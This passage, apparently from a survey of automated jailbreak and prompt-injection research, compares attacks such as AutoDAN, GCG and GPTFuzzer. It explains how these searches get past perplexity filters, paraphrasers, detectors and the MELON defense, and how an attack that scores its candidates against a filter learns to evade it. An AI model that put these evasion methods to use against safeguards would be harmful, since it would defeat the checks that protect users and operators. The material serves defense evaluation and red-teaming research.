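Liu and colleagues then added a filter that rejects any input above a perplexity threshold, which they set using the AdvBench requests. Each cell gives the ASR in percent, first without the filter and then with it. Success is judged by the refusal list.

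| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten DAN template | 34.2 / 34.2 | 36.2 / 36.2 | 2.3 / 2.3 |
| GCG | 97.1 / 39.2 | 98.1 / 40.6 | 45.4 / 0.0 |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 97.7 / 97.7 | 98.5 / 98.5 | 60.8 / 60.8 |

The filter blocked none of AutoDAN's successful attacks. It stopped GCG completely on Llama-2, but about 40% of GCG's successes on the other two models got through. GCG's prompts had an average perplexity of 1,532, but many of them could have had far lower values. GCG also stopped as soon as a reply contained no refusal phrase, so on the easier models some suffixes may have changed little from their repetitive starting text.

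In a smaller test with 100 requests on Vicuna, GPT-3.5 paraphrased each prompt before Vicuna saw it. GCG's ASR fell from 97% to 6% and AutoDAN-HGA's from 97% to 68%. In the paraphrases, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 usually dropped GCG's suffix because it was garbled, but kept the meaning of AutoDAN's template.

The 68% may be too high, because an attack counted as a success whenever the response matched nothing on the refusal list. If a paraphrase softened the request until it was harmless, Vicuna would answer it, and the answer would count as a success.

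The same 100 requests were also used to test adversarial training, in which developers add harmful requests to the model's training data. Against a model trained this way, GCG still succeeded 94% of the time and AutoDAN-HGA 93%, almost the same as without the training.

All of these tests of AutoDAN are static, because its fitness function included neither the filter nor the paraphraser. Its templates resisted the filter only because they began as prose. An attacker could adapt AutoDAN to the paraphraser by computing each template's fitness after paraphrasing, which would favor wording that still works after paraphrasing. Some later evaluations include the defense in the search. *DoubtProbe* (2026), for example, counts a candidate from a template search as successful only if it passes the whole defense and the judge then accepts the reply.

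### Readable text from gradients

The other attack called *AutoDAN*, by Sicheng Zhu, Ruiyi Zhang and colleagues, shows that a gradient attack can write readable text without a handwritten template. Like GCG, it adds a suffix to the request to make the model more likely to begin its reply affirmatively, but it writes the suffix one token at a time from left to right, as a language model writes a reply.

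For each new token, the search goes through two stages:

1. It scores every token in the vocabulary by adding two numbers: the gradient's estimate of how much the token would help the attack, multiplied by 3, and the log-probability that the model itself would write that token next. It keeps the best 512.
2. It runs the model on each of the 512 to replace the estimate with a true value, and scores each token $x$ as

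$$100\,\log P(\text{opening}\mid \text{request, suffix}, x) + \log p(x\mid \text{request, suffix}).$$

It then draws one token at random, strongly favoring high scores. It repeats both stages at the same position until the best token stops changing, fixes that token, and moves to the next position.

Because the two terms are added, the attack term can decide between tokens when several would read well, while the readability term decides when only one fits. Suppose the opening has a log-probability of −0.50 after token A and −0.48 after token B. Multiplied by 100, B's advantage is 2 points. In the middle of a sentence that could continue in many ways, the model might give A a log-probability of −2.0 and B −2.3. B then wins by 1.7 points, and the text still reads well. Halfway through a word that only A completes, A might have −0.1 and B −9, so A wins by almost 7 points.

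Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared this attack with GCG and with a version of GCG that adds a perplexity penalty. They optimized each suffix on 25 AdvBench requests and tested it on 25 new ones. Their filter used Vicuna-13B to measure the perplexity of the suffix alone. At their threshold of 884, it wrongly flagged 10% of more than 20,000 ordinary prompts from ChatGPT users. The middle columns give the ASR in percent, first without the filter and then with it.

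| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Pythia-12B | Perplexity of suffix (Vicuna-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 96.4 / 0.0 | 96.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 287,884 |
| GCG with perplexity penalty | 86.9 / 21.1 | 87.2 / 69.6 | 94.0 / 78.7 | 1,143 |
| Gradient-based AutoDAN | 88.0 / 88.0 | 89.3 / 89.3 | 95.5 / 95.5 | 12 |

Pythia is of little use for comparing the attacks because it complied with 84% of the requests without any attack. On Vicuna, which complied with 4%, the readable suffixes had an ASR about eight points lower than the unreadable ones before filtering and 88 points higher after it. Under the filter's model, the readable suffixes had lower perplexity than most ordinary user prompts, whose median was 126. The filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to reduce the readable attack's ASR below 60%.

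The penalty alone made GCG's suffixes far less strange but still left most of them above the threshold on Vicuna. GCG edits 20 fixed positions in any order, and changing an early token can make the tokens after it fit badly. Writing from left to right avoids this because each token only has to fit the text before it.

The GCG perplexity of 287,884 is about 190 times the 1,532 that Liu and colleagues reported for the same attack on a Vicuna model, but the two measurements used different suffixes, measuring models and text. The choice of text has a large effect because perplexity averages over tokens. If a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 280,000 follows a 20-token request with a perplexity of 50, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 3,700. Adding 60 tokens of ordinary text lowers it to about 280, well below a threshold of 884. Some filters therefore also check short slices of a prompt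 separately.

AutoDAN's templates transfer better than GCG's suffixes, and this seems to be more because they are readable than because they were found without gradients. Liu and colleagues suggested that gradients fit a suffix to the peculiarities of one model. But Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used gradients to optimize readable suffixes on Vicuna-7B alone, then tested them on the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure service. These suffixes jailbroke GPT-3.5 on 66% of attempts and GPT-4 on 29%, compared with 17% and 0% for GCG's.

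Still, unlike template searches, the method needs the weights of at least one model. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that it has trouble with Llama-2, on which they say genetic searches do well. But they point out that genetic searches need handwritten templates to start from, and that crossover and mutation keep the results close to those templates.

### Random search without a population

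A search without gradients can also produce garbled text. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion, 2024) puts the request into a handwritten template, adds a suffix, and uses plain random search to improve the suffix. The search changes a few tokens at random and keeps the change if it makes the target more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable word. This needs score access but no gradients, and the search keeps only one candidate at a time.

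With GPT-4 as the judge, the reported attack success rate was 100% on all three sizes of Llama-2. On models that resisted, starting from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request helped.

This shows that a search can work without a population when the feedback is fine-grained enough. It doesn't show that populations are useless, because the handwritten template contributed to the result and a different judge counted the successes. Token probabilities show whether each small change helps, so a search can use them to improve a single candidate step by step. GPTFuzzer needs a pool more because it gets only a yes or no for each reply.

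Readability and gradients therefore vary independently:

| | Readable text | Garbled text |
|---|---|---|
| Uses gradients | gradient-based AutoDAN | GCG |
| No gradients | AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer | random search on a suffix |

### Seconds per request

Liu and colleagues timed both attacks on one A100 GPU. AutoDAN-HGA averaged 715 seconds per request and GCG averaged 922, so AutoDAN-HGA took 22% less time. If these averages include failed runs, the gap per successful jailbreak is wider, at about 1,180 seconds for AutoDAN-HGA and 2,030 for GCG after dividing by their attack success rates on Llama-2.

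Liu and colleagues limited AutoDAN to 100 iterations and GCG to 1,000 steps, twice the 500 in Zou and colleagues' description. Both attacks stopped early when a reply contained no refusal phrase, so the averages depend heavily on how many requests failed and ran to the limit. With a limit of 500 steps, GCG would have taken less time per request but probably succeeded less often.

Early stopping also explains why better components made AutoDAN faster. The plain genetic algorithm, starting from an ordinary text, took 838 seconds. Starting from the DAN template cut that to 767, and using GPT-4 as a mutator cut it to 723, because finding a working template sooner saved more time than the GPT-4 calls added. Liu and colleagues still list computing time as a limitation of their method. At 715 seconds each, the 520 AdvBench requests would keep one GPU busy for more than four days.

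### One scale for all the searches

A full GCG run with default settings evaluates the loss 256,000 times. The table compares this with the largest budgets of the template searches.

| Search | Calculation | Maximum per request | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 500 steps × 512 candidates | 256,000 | loss evaluations |
| AutoDAN, population 256 | 100 iterations × 256 templates | 25,600 | loss evaluations |
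| AutoDAN, population 16 | 100 iterations × 16 templates | 1,600 | loss evaluations |
| GPTFuzzer, one request at a time | fixed limit | 500 | complete replies |
| GPTFuzzer, 100 requests together | 50,000 queries ÷ 100 | 500 | complete replies |
| ForgeDAN | 5 rounds × 10 templates | 50 | complete replies |
| TurboFuzzLLM, 200 requests together | 4,000 queries ÷ 200 | 20 | complete replies |

GCG's count is more than 12,000 times TurboFuzzLLM's, but this exaggerates the difference because the entries in the last column require different amounts of work.

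To evaluate the loss, the model processes the prompt together with the fixed opening and computes the probability of the opening in one pass, without generating any text. A GPU can run hundreds of these passes at once. Generating a complete reply takes one pass per token, and the passes must run one after another.

Prompts also differ in length. If a GCG prompt and its opening come to 60 tokens, and an AutoDAN template with its request and opening comes to 550, then GCG's 256,000 evaluations process about 15 million tokens and AutoDAN's 25,600 process about 14 million. Measured in tokens, the tenfold gap in the table almost disappears, which fits the modest difference in seconds. If GPTFuzzer's 500 queries each involve a 500-token prompt and a 300-token reply, they process 400,000 tokens, about a fortieth of GCG's total, but the model generates 150,000 of those tokens one after another.

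Some of the costs don't appear in the count at all:

- **Gradients.** GCG also computes one gradient per step. For this the GPU has to hold intermediate results from every layer of the network in memory.
- **Mutator calls.** When GPTFuzzer attacks one request at a time, it makes one mutator call for each query to the target. When it tests each template on 100 requests, it needs one call per 100 queries. AutoDAN calls its mutator mostly to write the starting population.
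- **Judge calls.** GCG can do without a judge until the end, but a fuzzer has to judge every reply. At the speeds Yu and colleagues measured, their RoBERTa judge would need about 20 minutes for 50,000 replies, while GPT-4 would need about 47 hours.

GCG's evaluations run privately on the attacker's own hardware, while searching on a commercial model means paying for each token and leaving a record with the company. For an attacker without a GPU, 500 paid replies may be cheaper than 256,000 local evaluations. An attacker worried about detection may prefer GCG.

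Reusing a suffix spreads the evaluations needed to find it over many requests. Optimizing one suffix on 25 requests takes up to 6.4 million evaluations if the attacker scores every candidate on all 25. But on Vicuna, the GCG suffixes that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues made this way also worked on 96% of new requests, and each further request needs only one query. GPTFuzzer's search for one general template can likewise be spread over many requests.

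*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared GCG with PAIR, an attack that refines prompts. PAIR found jailbreaks within several dozen queries, while GCG needed orders of magnitude more. The counts are right, but part of the gap comes from counting a quick loss evaluation and a complete reply each as one query.

GCG's running time can also limit how thoroughly it is tested. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), which tests a defense against several attacks, including GPTFuzzer, ran GCG on only 50 requests because it took so long. It also had GCG choose from the 32 most promising tokens at each position, while Zou and colleagues used 256. A defense that holds up against this reduced version of GCG might do worse against the full one.

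### Comparisons by other researchers

Researchers who introduce an attack have a reason to tune it more carefully than its rivals, so comparisons by others are more reliable. The broadest early independent comparison was HarmBench (2024), in which AutoDAN and GCG performed almost equally well on average.

*Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025), a later paper, compares GCG and GPTFuzzer as baselines for a new attack called JailExpert. Its researchers had reason to make JailExpert look good, but none to favor one baseline over the other.

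| Target model | GCG | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 54% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-3 | 37% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35% | 86% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 3% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 77% |
| Average | 26% | 66% |

GPTFuzzer did better than GCG on every model, by an average of 27 points on the three open models and 50 on the four commercial ones, where GCG had to reuse suffixes from Llama-2-7B. Much of GCG's deficit on the commercial models thus comes from its need for model weights, which GPTFuzzer doesn't require. Attackers face the same restriction, so the comparison is realistic, but it is weaker evidence of how well the two searches work when both have full access.

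In the ForgeDAN paper, Cheng and colleagues got an even lower figure for GCG, below 4% on all four target models, which they treated as black boxes. But they developed a rival attack, and their AutoDAN figures already looked suspiciously low.

GCG's ASR on Llama-2 varies widely with the test setup. It was 45% in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, 40% in the JailExpert comparison, 32.5% in HarmBench and 2% in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation by Niloy and colleagues in which suffix attacks reached up to 92.4% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2. These tests differed in their requests, judges and number of steps.

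The system prompt may also account for some of the spread. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues note that the original GCG experiments used Llama-2's old default system prompt, and that official guidance switched to an empty one in August 2023. A comparison between two attacks is hard to trust if one was tested with the old prompt and the other with the empty one.

Even careful comparisons usually run each attack with a single configuration. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that this understates what an attack can do, because different settings succeed on different requests. In its experiments with PAIR, the configurations together succeeded on a larger share of requests than the best one did alone. It predicts the same for AutoDAN and GCG but did not test them. Published tests have used AutoDAN population sizes from 16 to 256, so a ranking based on one size could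 easily change with another.

### Where gradient attacks still win

Gradients show their clearest advantage on Llama-2-7B in HarmBench, where GCG's attack success rate is 32.5% and AutoDAN's is 0.5%. A gradient can still guide the search when every candidate scores badly, but AutoDAN's selection stops working. Random search partly avoids this problem without gradients because it makes very small changes and can start from a suffix that worked elsewhere.

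Gradient attacks such as GCG and the gradient-based AutoDAN also don't need handwritten templates, because they write their suffixes from scratch. Training a model to refuse popular templates therefore doesn't remove their starting point, but it may leave a template-based search with no useful seeds. GPTFuzzer, for instance, did much worse on hard requests when its seeds had never worked on Llama-2.

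On undefended models, GCG's garbled suffixes also did slightly better than readable ones from the same family of methods, by seven or eight points on Vicuna and Guanaco and about five on Pythia, so an attacker who faces no filter gains nothing by using readable suffixes.

GCG beats AutoDAN on Llama-2, but another template search, GPTFuzzer, which uses only the model's replies, beat GCG on that model by 14 points in the JailExpert comparison.

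## Putting the defense inside the search: the twelve-defense study of 2025

Liu and colleagues' tests of AutoDAN against a perplexity filter and a paraphraser were static. An evaluator can make such a test adaptive by changing how fitness is computed, so that each candidate runs through the whole defended system, including any filter, extra instructions or second model, and the evaluator scores the output. Selection, crossover and mutation can stay the same.

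### A filter in the fitness function

Suppose the target sits behind a filter that estimates the probability that a prompt is an attack and blocks it if the estimate is above 0.5. The table shows three invented candidates. The judge's score is how harmful the target's reply is, out of 10, when the evaluator bypasses the filter.

| Candidate | Judge's score without the filter | Filter's estimate | Fitness if the filter returns only pass or block | Fitness if the filter returns its estimate |
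|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.09 |
| B | 7 | 0.60 | 0 | 2.8 |
| C | 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.8 |

The last column multiplies the judge's score by one minus the filter's estimate. Without the filter, A is the best candidate. If the filter returns only pass or block, all three score zero and the search picks its parents at random. With the estimates, B ranks first, C second and A third. The search would then build on B, which is already close to passing, and would probably drop A, the template that won the static test.

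To compute the last column, the evaluator needs both the filter's estimate and the target's reply to a prompt that the filter blocked. Developers testing their own system can get both, but an outside attacker usually sees only that the system refused.

*Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains attacking and defending models against each other, uses a similar rule. In its example, an attacker scores 0.29 when guard models are 71% confident that they should block its prompt, and 0.76 when they are 24% confident. An attacker scores zero if its prompt has drifted off the topic or the target's reply isn't harmful. Without these conditions, attackers could score highest by sending harmless prompts.

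For filters that return only pass or block, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, rank every candidate that passes above every blocked one and order each group by its usual fitness. In the example, A, B and C would keep their original order and could still become parents. A fourth candidate that passed would move to the top, even with a judge's score of only 2. Discarding blocked candidates would remove most of the population whenever a filter lets little through, and the test would then understate what an attacker could do. However, the ranking doesn't reflect that B is closer to passing than A, so the search has to get its first candidate past the filter partly by luck.

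### Flat scores

When all candidates have the same fitness, the search is random. If one mutation in 1,000 gets past a defense, 800 random tries have a 55% chance of finding at least one. If one in 10,000 does, the chance is about 8%, so the defense would survive most such tests, although an attacker with 50,000 tries would almost certainly break it.

*FlipJev* (2026) compares searches with and without graded feedback. Its target is a model that answers yes or no about an email, and the attack adds text to make it answer no. On three emails, random mutation without feedback never raised the probability of that answer above 0.07. An evolutionary search that used the probability as feedback flipped one of the emails after 1,089 queries. Hill climbing, which keeps improving a single candidate, flipped the same email after 964. On the other two emails, the evolutionary search reached 0.48 and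 hill climbing reached about 0.25. If the test had recorded only success or failure, 0.48 and 0.07 would both have been recorded as failures. This was a tiny experiment on a different task.

Fitness can also get close to its maximum before an attack succeeds. Alotaibi and Ahmed used AutoDAN's objective, the log-probability of an affirmative opening, in a genetic search against Vicuna-7B. With no defense, the median value at the end of the search was −0.001, a probability of 99.9% for that opening. This fitness can't exceed zero, so the search could barely raise it further, although about a quarter of the attempts still hadn't produced a harmful reply.

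A defense that returns only pass or block can still be vulnerable to search. Dong and colleagues describe two evolutionary attacks on image classifiers, SparseEvo and EvoIBA, that use only the label the classifier assigns. Such an attack can start from an image the classifier already gets wrong and change it step by step toward the image the attacker wants, checking each time that the label stays wrong. Similarly, a template search can start from a text that passes the filter but gets a useless reply, then improve the reply while still passing the filter. A genetic algorithm can do this by ranking passing candidates first.

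### Noisy scores

Some defenses are random. One type makes several copies of each prompt, changes some of the characters in each copy at random, and takes a vote over the model's replies. The same template may then work on one try and fail on the next. If a template's true success rate is $p$ and the evaluator tries it $n$ times, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

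At $p = 0.5$, this is 0.5 for one trial and 0.1 for 25.

Suppose one template works 50% of the time and another works 60% of the time. With one trial each and ties broken by a coin flip, the better one ranks first only 55% of the time. With 25 trials each, it ranks first about 76% of the time. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 takes about 200 trials each. But a budget of 800 queries covers only 32 templates at 25 trials each, or four at 200, so the evaluator has to choose between measuring candidates well and trying many of them.

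Noise also affects elitism. If 40 templates each work 10% of the time and the evaluator tries each one once, about four will score 100%. Unless the evaluator tests them again in later rounds, they will keep those scores and push out templates that work more often.

Even a system with no deliberate randomness can be noisy. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the target to always choose its most probable token, which should have made its replies repeatable, but when they reran 700 prompts, 6.3% of the replies were different. The GPU processes prompts in batches, and the makeup of a batch slightly affects rounding, which can decide between two almost equally likely tokens. Their judge also gave different verdicts on 4.7% of pairs of identical calls.

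The search varied much more. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the undefended model three times with different random seeds and compared which of 100 requests succeeded. The average correlation between two runs was 0.62. At a 74% success rate, this means about 15 of the 100 requests succeeded in one run but not the other. A single failed search is therefore weak evidence that a request is safe.

### Twelve defenses and one loop

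*The Attacker Moves Second*, released in October 2025 and presented at USENIX Security in 2026, is the largest adaptive test of this kind. Nasr and thirteen other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations attacked twelve published defenses. The original papers for most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Type of defense | How it works | Defenses tested |
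|---|---|---|
| Prompting | adds instructions, marks untrusted text or repeats the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
| Training | fine-tunes the model to resist attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | runs a separate detector on the text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Secret knowledge | uses a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | Data Sentinel, MELON |

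Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are defenses against jailbreaks. The other ten defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that a model reads while working for someone else. For example, a user asks an AI agent to summarize a calendar entry, and text hidden in the entry tells the agent to send an email. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

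Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as a loop that proposes candidates, scores them, selects the promising ones, and updates whatever produces the next candidates. GCG, a gradient attack, updates a suffix, an evolutionary search updates its population, and a human tester updates an idea of what might work. The study's other automated method, reinforcement learning, updates the weights of an attacking model.

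Their genetic search has three parts:

- **The controller** stores past candidates and chooses which to build on. It uses MAP-Elites, which keeps a grid like Rainbow Teaming's archive. Here the cells differ in the length and diversity of the candidates, and the controller keeps several separate populations, called islands.
- **The mutator** is Gemini 2.5 Pro. It receives a mixture of strong and randomly chosen past attempts, along with their scores and feedback, and writes new candidates.
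- **The scorer** runs each candidate on the defended system. A second language model, the critic, then grades the outcome from 1 to 10. The mutator gets both this number and text feedback, such as the target's output.

The search uses a critic because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, a yes-or-no result gives it no way to measure progress and essentially reduces it to random search. They also found log-probabilities unhelpful. When the defense was a detector, they fed its confidence score and its decision back into the search, so the attacker had the graded information in the last column of the table above.

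The budget was 800 queries per case, with no restarts. The researchers first tried a simpler algorithm with a single population, found that a version with islands and a grid did better in a few settings, and used that version for the rest without tuning it. They doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much. The selection rule mattered a lot in GPTFuzzer's ablation, but its mutator model rewrites templates without seeing how the target responded. A mutator that reads the scores and feedback can do some of the selection itself.

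### Results by defense

The study ran the genetic search on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent with tools for email, calendars, travel bookings and similar tasks. Each case pairs a user's task with an action the attacker wants the agent to take. Each cell gives the ASR in percent, first for the benchmark's own fixed attack and then for the search.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3-70B | MetaSecAlign-70B |
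|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 / 100 | 0 / 75 | 35 / 100 | 5 / 96 |
| Spotlighting | 28 / 99 | 0 / 47 | 28 / 99 | 1 / 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 / 95 | 0 / 69 | 25 / 100 | 4 / 99 |
| Protect AI | 15 / 90 | 0 / 81 | 31 / 94 | 6 / 94 |
| PromptGuard | 26 / 94 | 0 / 75 | 35 / 99 | 4 / 95 |
| Model Armor | 28 / 90 | 0 / 56 | 33 / 82 | 4 / 82 |
| PIGuard | 0 / 71 | 0 / 49 | 1 / 61 | 0 / 64 |
| MELON | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 23 / 95 | 0 / 84 |

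MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3-70B that its developers trained to ignore injected instructions. They had reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with the fixed attack and 96% with the search, almost as high as the 100% on ordinary Llama.

The search succeeded on at least 95% of the cases against both prompting defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, for every model except GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues conclude that these defenses add no robustness to the undefended model. The results fit that conclusion for three of the four models, but on GPT-5 Mini the search solved about 22 fewer of the 80 cases with Spotlighting than without a defense. Some of that difference could be chance, since runs of the search vary a lot. Nasr and colleagues expect that several parallel runs per case would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

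With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search succeeded in 90% to 94% of cases against three of the four detectors. It succeeded in 71% of cases against PIGuard, which did better than the other detectors on every model. PIGuard also blocked much more legitimate text. The Gemini agent completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a defense, 72% with PromptGuard, and 39% with either PIGuard or Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the detectors would keep any of their robustness if developers tuned them to a false-positive rate that users would accept.

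MELON runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarize the data, and it raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs, because that action probably came from the data and not from the user. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on Llama-3.3-70B. With feedback from the defended system but no other information about the defense, their search succeeded on 76% of cases, because it happened to find text that triggered the action in only one of the runs. When the mutator was given the design from MELON's paper and code, it quickly began writing text meant to behave differently in the two runs, and the ASR rose to 95%.

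Successful searches were short. Excluding failures, the median number of queries to the first success with Gemini 2.5 Pro was 13 with no defense, 46 with PIGuard and between 14 and 30 with the other defenses. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so Nasr and colleagues suspect that extra queries would help more in parallel searches than in longer ones.

Nasr and colleagues excluded "plan-then-execute" systems, such as CaMeL, from the test. In these systems, the agent decides which tools to use before it reads any untrusted data, so injected text can't add an action to the plan. The search would have been certain to fail on most of the chosen cases. They add that these systems can handle only some tasks. The high success rates therefore apply to defenses that leave the agent free to change its plan after reading untrusted data.

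Some defense developers now run this kind of search on their own work. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) includes a genetic search among the six adaptive attacks it runs on its own defense. The search has the same main parts, with a mutator model, a scorer that grades from 0 to 10, and a MAP-Elites population with islands. The attacker sees the agent's actions and whether the attack succeeded, but not the model's internals. Developers have less reason than an outsider to keep attacking their own defense when the search stalls, so the budget and the feedback matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

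### The search against human testers

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes in which people attacked agents on AgentDojo tasks. The participants watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, but they weren't told whether a defense was in place.

Twenty-nine scenarios, each a combination of a defense, a model and a task, appeared in both the competition and the automated tests. The search succeeded on 20 of them (69%) within 800 queries, while at least one participant succeeded on each of the 29.

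This comparison favors the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, and up to about 500 people tried each one, while the search had a single run. If one run of a search has a 30% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs succeeds is 97%, so Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would improve their search a lot.

A comparison with individuals is closer. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Even this comparison isn't entirely fair, because people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, while the search had the same budget for each.

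Success rates per submission are a poor measure of the defenses. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash on one task, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. The detector probably didn't make the agent easier to attack. Nasr and colleagues note that many submissions in an open competition come from beginners or from people who send the same thing repeatedly, so the rate depends heavily on who took part.

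The researchers conclude that defense developers should use human testers as well as automated searches, and spend time trying to break a defense by hand. The search found no completely new kind of attack. The strategies it tried already existed in the literature or on the internet, which suggests that the mutator was mostly recombining material from its training data.

### When the search exploits the scorer

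A search optimizes its score, which is only a stand-in for what the evaluator wants to measure. The study's clearest example comes from the reinforcement-learning attack on StruQ, where the score was based on how likely the target was to produce a certain string. The attacker learned to repeat the string many times in the prompt, which made the target likely to repeat it too. This raised the score without testing whether StruQ could resist an attack. A genetic search with the same score would tend to favor the same kind of prompt.

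For agents, the evaluator can avoid much of this by checking whether the agent carried out the attacker's action, though AgentDojo's automatic check sometimes made mistakes in the competition, and human judges had to settle appeals. For jailbreaks, a person or a model has to read the reply and decide whether it is harmful. Nasr and colleagues warn that the classifiers commonly used for this are themselves neural networks that an attack can fool.

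The judge's mistakes in GPTFuzzer mostly filled the pool with useless templates, but such mistakes matter more once a filter checks the target's replies. Suppose that 1,000 candidates produce 300 harmful replies and 50 harmless ones that the judge wrongly accepts, so 14% of the 350 counted successes are false. A filter that blocks 98% of the harmful replies and 10% of the others leaves 6 real successes and 45 false ones, so 88% of the remaining successes are judge errors. The measured ASR is then 5.1%, the true ASR is 0.6%, and the search will choose most of its parents from the errors. As the filter gets better at blocking harmful replies, the search increasingly rewards harmless replies that the judge mistakes for harmful ones.

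Nasr and colleagues recommend designing scores that match real success as closely as possible and reading what the attacker produces.

### Jailbreak defenses inside a template search

Nasr and colleagues attacked Circuit Breakers with reinforcement learning, reaching a 100% success rate on HarmBench's requests. They attacked RPO with reinforcement learning and gradients. They did not use their genetic search on any jailbreak defense. Their results against prompt-injection defenses support the general case for adaptive tests, but don't directly show how well a template search would do against a jailbreak defense.

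Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this more directly. They put seven jailbreak defenses, one at a time, inside a genetic search modeled on AutoDAN, with Vicuna-7B as the target and 100 requests from JailbreakBench. Each candidate was a sequence of sentences from a fixed pool of 30, followed by the request. Mutation replaced, added or removed a sentence. The search used a population of 24 and ran for 30 generations. Each defended search started from the undefended search's final prompts. A language model that took no part in the search judged the replies afterwards.

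Each ASR comes from three runs of 100 requests. The middle columns show how many prompts each defense blocked outright, first for unmodified requests and then for the prompts the search produced. Two defenses change how the model generates its reply instead of blocking prompts.

| Defense | Unmodified requests blocked | Search prompts blocked | ASR of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 74% |
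| Perplexity filter on short slices of the prompt | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Statistic for unusual tokens, no model involved | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Classifier on the target's activations, middle layer | 89% | 0% | 73% |
| Classifier on the target's activations, early layer | 21% | 0% | 75% |
| System prompt that encourages refusals | – | – | 75% |
| Vote over randomly altered copies | – | – | 65% |
| Guard model that checks prompts and replies | 98% | 96% | 3% |

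Five of the seven defenses made no measurable difference. The vote over altered copies lowered the ASR by nine points, more than chance would explain. The defended searches had a head start, so the 75% figures, slightly above the undefended 74%, don't mean that a defense helped the attacker.

The classifier that reads the target's middle-layer activations shows why a static test can mislead. It blocked 89% of the unmodified requests but none of the prompts from the search. Surprisingly, prompts didn't have to be optimized against the classifier to get past it. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the final prompts from every search against every defense. With this classifier in place, prompts from the undefended search succeeded 75% of the time, and prompts from the search against the classifier itself succeeded 73% of the time. The framing sentences alone were enough to make harmful requests look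 harmless to it.

With the guard model excluded, prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time on the system their own search had attacked and 69.5% on the others. Including the defense in the search helped more against defenses that change the model's generation. Against the system prompt that encourages refusals, prompts found without any defense succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 79% for prompts found with the defense in the search. For the vote over altered copies, the figures were 54% and 60%. These differences are rough because the comparison was run only once, but they suggest that an adaptive search gains little when ordinary templates already get past the defense.

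The guard model's 3% ASR, far below that of the other defenses, is partly a result of the search's design. The search can only choose and arrange framing sentences. The request stays in the prompt word for word, so the guard can recognize it whatever comes before it. The guard blocked 98% of the bare requests and 96% of the optimized prompts, so the search had almost no effect on it. When Alotaibi and Ahmed used a different attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, the ASR with the guard in place was 19%, with one-thirtieth of the search budget. GPTFuzzer has the same weakness because it also leaves the request unchanged. Including a defense in the fitness function helps only if the search can change what the defense checks.

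With the guard in place, the system also refused 26 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 8 for the undefended model.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then combined the defenses and attacked the whole stack. Without the guard, the other six let the search succeed on 57% of requests, compared with 65% for the strongest of them alone. Counting the requests on which the search beat all six defenses in separate tests would have given an estimate of 47%. One likely reason for the gap is noise. If an attack succeeds 95% of the time on a given request against each defense, six separate searches all succeed only about 74% of the time, so the estimate misses many requests that an attack on the whole stack would break. The six-defense stack also refused 82 of the 100 harmless requests.

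The study repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, where the search succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests without any defense. That was too few successes for most of the comparisons between defenses. When a search does badly against the undefended model, its failure against the defended one gives almost no information about the defense.

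## Tests of 2026 and defenses aimed at the search

Nasr and colleagues gave each search 800 queries against a fixed defense. Three tests from 2026 vary this setup. One runs a search for up to 5,000 queries, one updates the defense while the attack evolves, and one measures how much each further attempt adds to the attacker's success. In all three, the attackers try to steal secrets or mislead a system that works for someone else, not to jailbreak a model. Their success rates therefore don't carry over to jailbreak templates, but the way success grows with more attempts may.

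### Up to 500 rounds against one chatbot

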